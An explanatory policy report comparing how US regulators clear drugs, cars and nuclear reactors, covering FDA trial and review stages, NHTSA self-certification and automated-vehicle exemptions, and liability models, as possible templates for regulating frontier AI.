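# Premarket approval, manufacturer self-certification and licensing: how drugs, cars and reactors are cleared, and what this implies for frontier AI

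## What are the three regimes, and how do they differ?

United States law uses different procedures to decide whether drugs, cars and nuclear reactors are safe enough to use. Under premarket approval, a drug company needs the federal government's approval before it may sell a new medicine. Under self-certification, a carmaker declares that its vehicles meet federal standards and ships them to dealers without prior approval, and the government tests some of them afterward. Under licensing, a company must get permission to build a nuclear reactor and must clear a further check before running it.

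Policymakers are now comparing the three regimes as possible templates for regulating frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a process that would allow future AI models to be released only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). On June 2 President Donald Trump signed an order that sets up federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release (Fortune, 2026). In October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026).

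Frontier AI is loosely defined. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes frontier systems as usually general in purpose, costly to develop, open to misuse and capable of creating risks for society as a whole, but this description provides no test for whether a particular model qualifies. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, July 2026) still listed the meaning of "frontier model" among the open questions about the government's voluntary reviews.

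### The three agencies

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs may go on sale. According to FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, a company tests its drug in the laboratory and in animals, then in people, and sends the evidence and a proposed label to the agency's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research. The center's physicians, statisticians, chemists, pharmacologists and other scientists review the submission and approve the drug if they find that its benefits outweigh its known and potential risks for the intended patients. The center does some limited research but "doesn't actually test drugs itself". The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* explains that the company also needs FDA's permission before it gives an experimental drug to a human subject.

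The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which set performance rules for equipment such as brakes, lamps, seat belts and fuel systems. The manufacturer certifies that each vehicle complies. NHTSA issues no approval stickers or certificates, according to its *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 account of its compliance office. Each year the office picks a sample of new vehicles, buys them from dealers so that they match what a customer would get, and pays independent laboratories to test them. If a vehicle appears to fail, NHTSA investigates, which can lead to a recall that requires the manufacturer to notify owners and fix the fault. NHTSA can also recall a vehicle that poses an unreasonable safety risk even where no standard applies, according to its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*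 (2016).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency under five commissioners, licenses commercial reactors. Most of the plants now running were licensed in two steps. The company first got a construction permit, which allowed it to build the plant but not operate it. During construction it completed the design and applied for an operating license, and the NRC reviewed the plant again. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply instead for a combined license, submitting all the required information at the start. The NRC still authorizes operation only after verifying that the company has completed a list of inspections, tests and analyses and met the criteria attached to them, according to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. A third route, known as Part 53, opened on April 29, 2026. The NRC reviews a construction application for what its *Pre-application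 Process* calls "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety.

### Five questions to put to each regime

The three regimes grew out of different crises, and nobody designed them as a set. Under premarket approval, a firm may not sell a product until a regulator has reviewed test evidence and approved the sale. This is one form of what Carpenter and Ezell call "approval regulation", in which a regulator uses data from compulsory tests to decide whether a firm may proceed. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product meets published standards and may sell it at once, subject to later enforcement. Under staged licensing, a firm needs separate permissions for successive steps, such as building a facility and then running it.

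| | Premarket approval (drugs, FDA) | Self-certification (cars, NHTSA) | Staged licensing (reactors, NRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Congress, in general terms; FDA applies it drug by drug | NHTSA, as detailed performance rules for all vehicles | Congress in general terms; NHTSA's counterpart, the NRC, in regulations and in conditions on each license |
| Who runs the tests? | The drug company | The carmaker before sale; laboratories under contract to NHTSA on a sample after sale | The company that applies for the license |
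| Who decides? | FDA | The carmaker | The NRC |
| When does the decision fall? | Before human trials, and again before sale | Before sale, with government checks afterward | Before construction, and again before operation |
| Who must prove what? | The company must show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use | The carmaker must certify compliance; NHTSA must build the case that a vehicle breaches a standard or has a safety defect | The company must give reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect the public |

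The three regimes differ least on testing, since in all of them the firm produces most of the evidence. FDA reviews the company's trials. The NRC, when it certifies a standard reactor design for use at many sites, relies primarily on information from the applicant. NHTSA leaves carmakers even more freedom. They must certify that their vehicles meet its standards, but they can choose how to establish this. NHTSA publishes step-by-step test procedures, but NHTSA (2020) restated in a Federal Register notice that the test conditions in the standards govern the agency's own compliance testing, and that a carmaker need not design a vehicle so that the agency can run those tests on it.

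The regimes differ in who decides to clear a product and when. Independent testing is a poor way to tell them apart. If anything, it is more typical of the regime without government approval, since the car regulator has no power to approve vehicles but routinely buys finished ones and has an outside laboratory test them.

That difference matters most when the regulator is slow, short of staff or unsure. If FDA does nothing about an application, the drug stays off the market, but if NHTSA does nothing about a car, sales continue. The burden of proof also differs, because a drug company must persuade FDA before it can sell its product, whereas NHTSA must make its case before it can force a carmaker to act. NHTSA's engineers first examine the failed test with the manufacturer, and the agency may then open a formal investigation. If the manufacturer still announces no recall, the agency must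 issue an initial decision and offer a public hearing before its administrator can make a final decision.

The regimes are less distinct in law than in the table. Drug regulation also has stages, because permission to test in people comes years before permission to sell. Part of it resembles self-certification. For many nonprescription medicines, FDA publishes a monograph, which FDA's *How Drugs are Developed and Approved* compares to a recipe book of acceptable ingredients, doses and labels. A company that follows the monograph may sell its product without prior approval. FDA can allow this because the ingredients are familiar. A new molecule has no monograph, so someone has to review the evidence for that specific molecule.

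### Two kinds of error

Any check on a product can produce a false approval, which lets a harmful product through, or a false rejection, which keeps out or delays a beneficial one. With tests of a given quality, a regulator can make one error rarer only by making the other more common.

Suppose 10 of 100 new products are harmful and 90 are beneficial, but nobody can tell in advance which are which. Suppose also that a strict gate stops 90 percent of the harmful products and 30 percent of the beneficial ones, while a lax gate stops 40 percent of the harmful products and 10 percent of the beneficial ones.

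| | Harmful products let through (false approvals) | Beneficial products stopped (false rejections) | Products on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict gate | 1 | 27 | 64 |
| Lax gate | 6 | 9 | 87 |

Moving from the lax gate to the strict one avoids 5 false approvals and adds 18 false rejections. If each harmful product does the same damage and each beneficial product the same good, the strict gate is better when the damage is more than 18/5, or 3.6, times the good. A product that might kill thousands of people easily meets that condition, but a slightly defective windshield wiper probably does not.

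The answer also depends on how common harmful products are. If both gates stay the same but only 1 product in 100 is harmful, the strict gate prevents half a false approval on average and causes about 20 extra false rejections. To justify the strict gate, the damage from a harmful product would have to be nearly 40 times the good from a beneficial one. Two people who value safety equally can therefore disagree about a gate because they disagree about the share of products that are harmful.

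A trial that separates harmful from beneficial products more accurately can reduce both false approvals and false rejections. It takes money and time, though, and the delay is itself a form of false rejection for anyone who needed the product sooner.

Self-certification changes this calculation because the first decision is easier to correct. When a carmaker wrongly certifies a vehicle, the error is much like a false approval, but a recall can limit the damage. The lax gate in the example looks better the faster the regulator can find the 6 harmful products and remove them from the market.

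### Control before harm and control after it

All three regimes try, at least in part, to reduce risk before anyone gets hurt. The main alternative is liability, which lets firms do as they judge best and makes them pay when they injure someone. A firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and it usually knows its own business better than an official does. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four considerations for judging when this reasoning fails: whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether it would be sued at all, whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, and what each system costs to administer.

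A companion paper gives the mathematics. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm spends an amount *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *h*,

which means spending on care until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected harm. A firm under liability sees a different sum. If its assets are *y* and the chance that victims sue after an accident is *q*, it minimizes

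*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*),

because it cannot lose more than it owns and pays nothing if nobody sues. Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets could do $50 billion of harm and faces an even chance of a suit. It will weigh an accident as a loss of $0.5 billion, one hundredth of the true figure, and spend too little on care.

Regulation avoids this dilution, but the regulator in the model cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard suited to a firm of average danger. This standard requires more than is worthwhile from safer firms and too little from riskier ones. Regulation therefore does better than liability when *q* or *y* is low enough, or when firms are similarly dangerous.

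In Shavell's numerical example, whether liability or a uniform standard works better depends on firms' assets and their chance of being sued. Potential harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000, and the best uniform standard, used alone, requires $86.12 of care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of facing suit, liability alone does better than that standard. Combining the two does better still: the best standard drops to $70, and the threat of suits leads most firms to exceed it. If firms have $60,000 in assets and a 50 percent chance of facing suit, the standard does better than liability, and combining them brings no improvement because the threat of suits is too weak.

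Liability has an advantage when firms know their own risks better than the regulator does. But if firms underestimate a danger that the regulator understands, liability will not make them careful enough, however large their assets, and a standard can correct the mistake. Shavell thought this kind of mistake plausible for many health and environmental risks, which take medical or epidemiological expertise to assess. Liability is also generally cheaper to administer, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator must check careful and careless firms alike.

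Reactors fit the case for regulation most plainly, because a severe accident could cost more than the operator owns. Shavell's examples of such extreme losses include nuclear accidents and the mass use of drugs with harmful side effects. With drugs, the difficulty of tracing harm is at least as important. A patient who has a heart attack while taking a new medicine may never learn whether the medicine caused it. The information condition fits drugs less well, because the company generally knows its molecule better than FDA does, which by itself would favor liability. Premarket approval addresses this by making the company generate evidence and give it to FDA. Before the trials, the company may not know the drug's effects either.

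The case for control in advance is weaker for cars. A crash leaves a wreck and identifiable victims, and a large carmaker can pay for most of the injuries that one defect causes, although a defect may be mistaken for driver error for some time. Congress still required every vehicle to meet federal standards before sale, rather than leaving safety to the courts. Shavell notes that patchy or random enforcement of a standard would not essentially change his model's results. Compliance generally doesn't protect a firm from lawsuits, so standards and liability usually operate together.

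A recall happens after sale, and often after the first injuries, but it can prevent further injuries from other vehicles with the same fault. Recalls are therefore useful when a fault injures a few people at a time, but they help little if the first failure does most of the damage.

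## How does the FDA decide whether a drug may be sold?

FDA's control over a drug starts years before anyone asks to sell it, because human trials need the agency's permission. The company responsible for the drug, which FDA calls the sponsor, must also keep the agency informed while the trials run. The sponsor is the firm that prepares and submits the application, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, and need not have discovered the drug.

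### Animal studies and the 30-day wait

The sponsor first studies the drug in the laboratory and in animals, mainly to learn whether it is toxic and at what dose. These studies help researchers choose doses for the first human trial, but they cannot show how the drug will act in people.

The sponsor then files an investigational new drug application. According to FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the application must contain the animal data, manufacturing details, the results of any earlier human research, and a study plan, or protocol, for each proposed trial. An FDA team has 30 days to review it. A medical officer examines the clinical plans, a statistician the trial design, a pharmacologist the animal studies, and a chemist the drug's stability and impurities.

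If FDA raises no objection in those 30 days, the trial may begin, whereas a drug may not be sold just because FDA has not acted on the application. To stop a trial, FDA must impose a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or halts one that is running. The grounds include unreasonable risk to participants, unqualified investigators, misleading material for volunteers and too little information about the trial's risks. Holds are rare, and FDA more often sends comments meant to improve the trial.

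*PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets a goal for FDA to respond within 30 days to 90 percent of sponsors' complete answers to the concerns behind a hold. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), drug companies pay fees toward the cost of reviews, and FDA commits to timetables. FDA works out these commitments with the industry and other interested groups, so companies help negotiate the timetable for reviews of their own products.

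### Three phases of trials

FDA's guide gives the typical size and length of each phase, and the approximate share of drugs that move on from it. The last column of the table shows those shares multiplied together.

| | Participants | Length | Share that move on | Drugs left of 100 that entered Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | 70% | 70 |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% | 23 |
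| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | 6 or 7 |

FDA offers these shares as round figures without naming a period or a data set, so the final column is only a rough guide.

Researchers usually run Phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers, although they test cancer drugs in patients with the relevant cancer. They raise the dose to find out how much the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. In Phase 2, they give the drug to people with the disease. These trials are generally too small to establish a benefit, but they help the sponsor choose a dose and plan the next trials.

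Phase 3 includes the pivotal trials, which supply the main evidence for approval. Because its trials are larger, it also produces most of the safety data and can reveal rarer side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 300 people has about a 26 percent chance of including at least one such case. With 3,000 people taking the drug, the chance is about 95 percent.

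The FDA rejects some drugs after Phase 3, but sponsors themselves drop most of the drugs that fail earlier. A company that sees poor Phase 2 results usually stops development, so the FDA never has to decide whether to approve the drug.

### How FDA shapes trials before it decides

A sponsor can ask FDA for advice at any time, including before the first human trial and after Phase 2. For a pivotal trial, it can also ask the agency to assess the protocol, provided it has already met with the review division at the end of Phase 2. The sponsor sends specific questions, such as whether the chosen measure of success could support a claim that the drug works, and FDA replies in writing within 45 days. If FDA disagrees with the design, it must explain why.

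Sponsors do not have to follow the FDA's suggestions, and the agency gives them wide latitude in designing trials. But a company that ignores the advice may spend years on a trial that the agency later finds inadequate.

Carpenter and Ezell use formal models of approval regulation to explain why companies test more under this system than they would by choice. The regulator usually demands stronger evidence for launching a product than the company would demand of itself. Suppose a drug has an even chance of working and would earn $1 billion on the market, and a trial that would settle the question costs $100 million. A company free to sell at once has little reason to spend that money on a trial that might ruin sales. If it cannot sell without the trial, it expects to earn $500 million by spending $100 million, so it runs the trial.

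If the drug has only a 5 percent chance of working, expected earnings fall to $50 million, less than the cost of the trial, and the company abandons the drug. The requirement thus keeps many weak drugs from reaching the FDA. But one in 20 of the drugs abandoned at those odds would have worked, and these false rejections never show up in the FDA's decisions.

Companies also have a reason to keep the FDA's trust, because a good reputation with the agency can make approval faster and more likely. New drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals.

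In the models, the regulator sees every experiment. This is nearly true for drugs, since the FDA follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the sponsor, but Carpenter and Ezell note that a sponsor may hold some Phase 3 records that the FDA does not.

### The application and the review clock

After the trials, the sponsor assembles a new drug application containing the trial reports, the animal and manufacturing data and a proposed label. The FDA encourages a meeting, generally at least two months before submission, to agree on what a complete application should include. The sponsor may send a few minor items up to 30 days late if the FDA has agreed, but the full report of a Phase 3 trial must be in the initial submission.

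FDA then has 60 days to decide whether to file the application, which means accepting it for full review. It can refuse if the application is incomplete. The sponsor can still insist on a review, but it loses the usual meetings, and FDA generally will not ask for missing information or read amendments. If FDA accepts the application, it writes to the sponsor by day 74 with a planned timetable and any problems it has noticed.

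The timetable depends on whether the drug gets a standard or a priority review. For a new molecular entity, broadly a drug whose active ingredient FDA has not approved before, the review clock starts at the end of the 60-day filing period. The main dates below are counted from the day FDA receives the application.

| | Standard review | Priority review |
|---|---|---|
| Filing decision | Day 60 | Day 60 |
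| Letter on early problems | Day 74 | Day 74 |
| Inspections complete | Month 10 | Month 6 |
| Latest date for an advisory committee, if FDA holds one | Month 10 | About month 6½ |
| Decision | Month 12 | Month 8 |

For other new drug applications, such as one for a new form of a known ingredient, FDA counts from the day it receives the application, so the goals are 10 and 6 months in all. FDA aims to meet the decision date for 90 percent of applications. It can extend the date by three months, once per review cycle, if the sponsor submits major new data or if FDA finds that it must inspect a factory the sponsor didn't list.

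In practice, the FDA is rarely late. As of September 30, 2025, it had met its review-time goals 100 percent of the time for both standard and priority reviews of new molecular entities from that fiscal year. This figure measures only speed, since a timely refusal counts the same as a timely approval.

FDA's reviewers divide the evidence by discipline. Midway through the review they meet internally, then call the sponsor to describe the problems they have found. A second meeting, late in the review, covers major deficiencies and any further analyses the sponsor might submit. For some drugs, FDA also convenes an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss questions the agency sets, but it does not have to follow the committee's advice.

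Meanwhile, inspectors check whether clinical sites, laboratories and factories follow federal rules for good practice. The FDA tries to finish these inspections two months before the decision is due, which leaves some time to fix any problems.

The label sets out the uses, doses and warnings that FDA has agreed to, and much of it comes directly from the trials. An approval therefore covers a particular molecule for particular uses, and the company cannot lawfully promote the drug for others. FDA also reviews the brand name, because a pharmacist might confuse two drugs whose names look or sound alike.

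At the end of its review, FDA either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter listing the reasons it cannot approve the application as it stands. The sponsor can correct the faults and resubmit, and FDA then aims to act within two or six months, depending on how much new material it must review. The sponsor can also appeal to more senior officials, who aim to answer within 30 days. FDA had begun publishing these letters, but in November *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that it seemed to have stopped.

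The current user-fee agreement runs until September 30, 2027. In August 2026, FDA released a proposed successor for the following five years. According to *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026), the proposal would keep the same review goals for new drugs and add an outside assessment of the first round of reviews, partly to reduce the number of complete response letters.

### Faster routes

Under priority review, the FDA aims to decide sooner but requires the same evidence from the sponsor. The agency reserves it for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment, diagnosis or prevention of a serious condition. If such a drug also meets an important public health need, reviewers may aim to decide at least a month before the priority review target date.

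Accelerated approval lets FDA approve a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. Patients can then get the drug before anyone has shown that it helps them live longer or feel better, and the sponsor generally has to confirm the benefit afterward. If the surrogate turns out to be misleading, FDA will have approved a drug that lacks the predicted benefit.

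Both routes remain in force in December 2026, but the status of a newer one is less clear. In June 2025 FDA announced a pilot that gives selected drugs a national priority voucher and aims to review them in one to two months. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five grounds for selection, including large unmet medical needs, lower prices and moving manufacturing to the United States. Voucher holders can submit parts of an application early, so some of the review happens before the official clock starts. FDA's review team discusses its own recommendation with a council that includes senior officials, but the usual FDA center makes the decision, under the same legal standard as for other drugs.

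The program drew criticism for its speed and for how FDA chose the drugs. Peter Stein, a former head of FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA: Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*. Critics also asked whether the program favored companies that met President Trump's demands, for example on drug prices.

By November 2026 FDA had awarded vouchers to 22 drugs and approved 12 of them. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, relays a Reuters report that the agency had shelved the pilot. It had awarded no vouchers since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May, and career scientists were again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still in the program. The Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, says the pilot continues, and FDA's *FAQs* leave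 open the possibility of further awards. The program therefore still officially exists, but new entrants cannot count on a review in one or two months.

Another pilot, Split Real Time Application Review, lets some companies seeking a new use for an existing drug submit most of their data about two months early. It is part of the current user-fee agreement, but the FDA proposes to drop it from the next one.

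Faster reviews can save only a limited part of the time it takes to develop a drug. McGovern reports that the vouchers brought approval forward by eight months or more for several drugs. But the clinical phase of development lasts about 95 months on average, according to a report by ASPE, the health department's policy research office.

### Suzetrigine, from Phase 1 to approval

Suzetrigine, a non-opioid painkiller that Vertex Pharmaceuticals sells as Journavx, illustrates these steps. It blocks a channel that carries pain signals in nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Vertex (2021) announced on April 26 that Phase 1 results in healthy volunteers supported moving the drug to Phase 2.

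Vertex then ran two Phase 2 trials, one in 303 patients recovering from a tummy tuck (abdominoplasty) and one in 274 recovering from bunion surgery. Each trial compared several doses with a placebo and included a group taking hydrocodone, an opioid, with acetaminophen. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 at set times over 48 hours. The main measure was the sum of each patient's reductions in pain from the starting level, weighted by time, so a patient whose pain stayed two points lower throughout would score 2 × 48 = 96.

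Both trials met their main goal, as BioCentury's *Amid push to diversify beyond CF, Vertex's pain readout sets up pivotal* reported on March 31, 2022. Only the highest dose did significantly better than the placebo, according to the review article *Beyond Opioids*. Vertex took that dose, 100 milligrams at first and then 50 every 12 hours, into Phase 3.

The pivotal trials used the same two operations, with 1,118 abdominoplasty patients and 1,073 bunion surgery patients. Their design followed regulators' expectations for testing acute pain drugs. According to *Suzetrigine: A novel nonopioid systemic analgesic*, regulators expect such trials to be randomized and double-blind, to use pain scores that patients report themselves, and to account for any other painkillers the patients take.

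Suzetrigine beat the placebo by 48.4 points after abdominoplasty and by 29.3 after bunion surgery, according to *Suzetrigine: A Novel Non-Opioid Analgesic for Acute Pain Management*. Dividing those differences by 48 hours gives an average of about 1.0 and 0.6 points on the 10-point pain scale. The drug did not prove superior to the opioid combination, but approval did not require it to.

The pivotal trials measured only two days of treatment, so Vertex also ran a trial without a comparison group, where 256 patients took suzetrigine for up to 14 days. According to FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots*, this trial included people whose pain was not caused by surgery.

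On July 30, 2024, Vertex (2024) announced that FDA had accepted the application for priority review, with a target date of January 30, 2025. The review clock is eight months, so FDA had received the application around the end of May. FDA approved the drug on the target date, about 45 months after Vertex had announced the move to Phase 2. The review took eight of those months, and running the trials and preparing the application took most of the rest, even though patients in the pivotal trials needed only 48 hours of treatment.

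## How does a car reach the market without approval?

Unlike Vertex with suzetrigine, a carmaker needs no government decision on a new model's brakes or crash protection before it sells the car.

### From the standard to the label

The government makes its main decision earlier, when NHTSA writes a safety standard. The agency gathers crash data, compares possible remedies, and develops a performance requirement and a matching test procedure. It then publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule. Anyone who disagrees has 45 days to ask for reconsideration. The law requires each standard to be "objective". Under an interpretation from the 1970s, which NHTSA explained in its 2016 policy on automated vehicles, this means a test must be able to give identical results whenever its conditions are exactly the same.

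The brake standard for cars and light trucks, FMVSS No. 135, is an example of such a rule. In its basic stopping test, a car traveling at 100 kilometers (62 miles) an hour must stop within 70 meters. The parking brake must hold the vehicle still for five minutes on a 20 percent slope, facing uphill or downhill. Manufacturers can choose how to design brakes that meet these performance limits, but the standard also prescribes some equipment. A mechanical device must keep the parking brake engaged, so that it holds if the power fails. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the driver must also be able to apply the main brakes with a foot pedal.

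The company chooses how to check its cars. Under the United States Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020), it must certify their compliance when it delivers them to a dealer. It may not issue the certificate if a reasonably careful company would have reason to know that it was materially false or misleading, even if the company itself did not know.

Suppose a company tests three prototypes, and they stop in 66, 68 and 69 meters. All three meet the 70-meter limit, but production cars vary, and some could need more distance. A careful company would run more tests or improve the brakes before certifying thousands of cars. If it does this work properly and some cars still exceed the limit, it had no reason to distrust its certificate when it issued it, but it will generally have to recall the cars.

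The company must show its certification on a label permanently fixed to the vehicle, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. It can then sell the car.

### How NHTSA chooses what to test

NHTSA cannot test every model against every standard each year, so it looks for the combinations that pose the most risk. It ranks standards by the deaths and injuries at stake, and also considers complaints, recalls and past test failures. When choosing vehicles, its compliance office favors models that sell well, have been redesigned or use new technology.

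NHTSA gets some of its compliance information from manufacturers. Its *Annual Motor Vehicle and Child Restraint Compliance Information Requests* (2025) describes a letter that the agency plans to send to about 26 vehicle manufacturers each March, asking for production estimates, technical details and certification information. The agency expects each company to spend about 26 hours a year on its reply.

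From April 2024 through March 2025, the office ran 118 tests on vehicles and 373 on equipment, including child seats, according to NHTSA's *Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance Quarterly Metrics*. The totals for 2023 were similar, at 117 and 398, according to earlier NHTSA figures. The agency's research on how its rules apply to automated vehicles covered 81 safety standards, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*. Many of these standards apply only to certain vehicles or parts, but 118 tests are still too few to check most models even once against each relevant standard.

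The quarterly figures don't include how many vehicles failed. In 2016 NHTSA described violations, especially serious ones, as rare. A failure rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because the office picks vehicles it considers riskier than average. The tests probably do more to deter carelessness than to find every fault, since a company cannot know which of its cars NHTSA will buy.

### Europe and the EPA approve first

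European countries use type approval, in which a government authority approves a vehicle model before sale. In the European Union, the manufacturer applies to one country's authority, whose approval is valid throughout the EU. A laboratory designated by the authority tests a sample vehicle or supervises the manufacturer's own tests, and the authority checks that the factory can keep producing cars that match the sample. The manufacturer, rather than the authority, then issues a certificate with each car declaring that it matches the approved type.

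Type approval can stop a bad design before anyone buys it. Its weakness is that a manufacturer can prepare the test sample with special care, whereas NHTSA tests the cars that dealers sell. Since September 2020, EU countries have also had to test cars already on the market.

In the United States, manufacturers certify the safety of their own cars, but emissions need government approval. Under the Clean Air Act, a company may not sell a new car without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The company groups vehicles with similar engines and emission controls, tests a representative vehicle from each group and submits the results. The EPA reviews them, repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory and issues a certificate for one model year. This process relies on the tests being sound, and Volkswagen obtained certificates for diesel cars it had rigged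 to pass them.

### Technology that no standard covers

Self-certification has a gap because a company certifies only that its car meets existing standards. A feature that no standard covers needs no certificate.

When software drives a car, no driving examiner has tested its decisions and no federal standard applies to them. Kevin Vincent, a former chief counsel of NHTSA, traces this gap in *A Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Deployment and Safety* (2021) to an old division of labor, in which the states license drivers and the federal government regulates vehicles, and to federal standards that assume a human driver. Those standards cover brakes and tires, but not the decision to brake. Some states have written their own rules for automated vehicles, but they may not regulate a vehicle's design in ways that conflict with federal standards.

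NHTSA acknowledged in 2016 that no specific federal rule prevents the sale of an automated car if it has a conventional design and meets the existing standards. The software that drives the car does not trigger a federal review before sale. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, has put thousands of automated cars on the road by adapting conventional models. However, a company that removes the steering wheel and pedals may breach rules written for human drivers and need NHTSA's permission before sale, even if its software is better.

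### Exemptions as a form of approval

A company whose vehicle cannot meet a standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption. One route lets the agency exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years if the company shows that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, called this "prospective approval by another name" in *Congress' automated driving bills are both more and less than they seem* (Robohub, 2017).

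Exemptions can be slow to get. NHTSA said in 2016 that it would rule on simple requests involving automated vehicles within six months. Nuro, which makes small driverless delivery vehicles, waited more than 15 months for its exemption, from October 2018 to February 2020. General Motors announced in October 2020 that it would withdraw a petition NHTSA was still considering. In 2024, GM stopped work on its Origin robotaxi, partly because of regulatory uncertainty about the vehicle's lack of manual controls, as Transport Topics reported.

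On July 29, 2026, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox won the first exemption for paid rides in a robotaxi without human controls. NHTSA found the vehicle as safe as one that meets the waived standards, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public. It must report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where the vehicles run. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption, or change its conditions as it learns how the vehicles behave. Zoox had 105 vehicles at the time. It still needs state and local approval to charge passengers.

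These conditions cover much more than the missing controls. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, said that Zoox's systems clearly exceeded the performance the standards required, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system worked properly. An exemption gives NHTSA leverage over driving software that it doesn't have when a company certifies a conventional car itself.

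Companies have ways to avoid asking for permission, though. Smith pointed out that an established carmaker may put noncomplying vehicles on the road for testing or evaluation, and that a pilot project can plausibly be described that way for years. On Smith's reading of the statute, a developer could also run its own uncertified fleet within a single state.

### The 2016 idea of premarket approval

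In its 2016 policy, NHTSA raised premarket approval as a way to fill the gap, without endorsing it, and asked for comments on two versions. Both would have required a new law. In the full version, Congress would ban the sale of highly automated vehicles until NHTSA had tested prototypes and judged them safe. In the hybrid version, companies would keep certifying the features that existing standards covered, and NHTSA, or an outside expert under its supervision, would approve the rest. As the agency wrote new standards, features would move from approval to self-certification.

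The agency saw serious obstacles to full approval. It had no agreed measures or test procedures for automated driving, so its engineers would at first have had to rely on judgment, and manufacturers could not have predicted what they would decide. Full approval would also have required many more resources. The Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft designs, said that it deals with only a few manufacturers and rarely has to review an entirely new airliner. There are more carmakers, and they release new models every year.

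The annual model schedule is probably the smallest of these obstacles, since the EPA already issues certificates for each model year. But the EPA measures a limited set of pollutants over fixed driving cycles, which is much easier than judging how a car will perform in city traffic.

Opponents of premarket approval worried most about delay. The American Action Forum, a center-right research group, argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Developers Should Be Encouraged To Search For Safety* (2016) that NHTSA's existing powers, together with insurance and lawsuits, made approval largely unnecessary. It noted that bringing an airliner to market takes about eight years, compared with two to four for a car. But by its own figures, flight testing and certification take only one of those eight years, so approval explains little of the difference. Its stronger argument is that automated cars improve as companies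 learn from driving on the road, and a regulator that had to clear every new software version would hold back improvements as well as mistakes.

The legal scholar Amin Yacoub has argued that NHTSA should instead review all new vehicle technology before sale, much as FDA reviews drugs. *Designing a Regulatory Check on Autonomous Vehicles*, an account of Yacoub's work in The Regulatory Review, says Yacoub considers this necessary because nobody knows the risks of the new systems. Yacoub adds that recalls also reduce manufacturers' sales and customer loyalty. The account cites nearly 400 reported crashes, six of them fatal, in cars equipped with autopilot between July 2021 and May 2022. Without the number of miles driven, that count cannot show whether these cars crashed more often than others.

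Approving automated cars the way FDA approves drugs would also leave NHTSA's main problem unsolved, because someone would first have to decide what counts as passing. FDA could judge suzetrigine by patients' pain scores, a measure that both it and the company accepted.

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary program, AV STEP. Companies would report and disclose more about their automated vehicles, and independent assessors would examine the vehicles' safety, in return for possible exemptions. Mondaq's *Driving into 2026* dates the proposal to the last days before the Trump administration took office. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026, because industry comments suggested that few companies would join. The main carmakers' association said the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants, while the National Safety Council wanted the program to be mandatory.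 The industry's reluctance makes sense because a company that can certify a conventional car already has access to the market and gains little from volunteering for more scrutiny.

### Rewriting the standards in 2026

On the day it withdrew AV STEP, NHTSA proposed changing the brake standard for automated vehicles without manual driving controls. Crowell & Moring set out the main differences.

| | Vehicles with manual controls | Automated vehicles without them |
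|---|---|---|
| What applies the main brakes | A foot pedal | A component that turns an electronic command into braking force |
| Where the stopping distance starts | When force reaches the pedal | When the system transmits the command |
| Who must be able to see the brake warning light | The driver | People in every seat |
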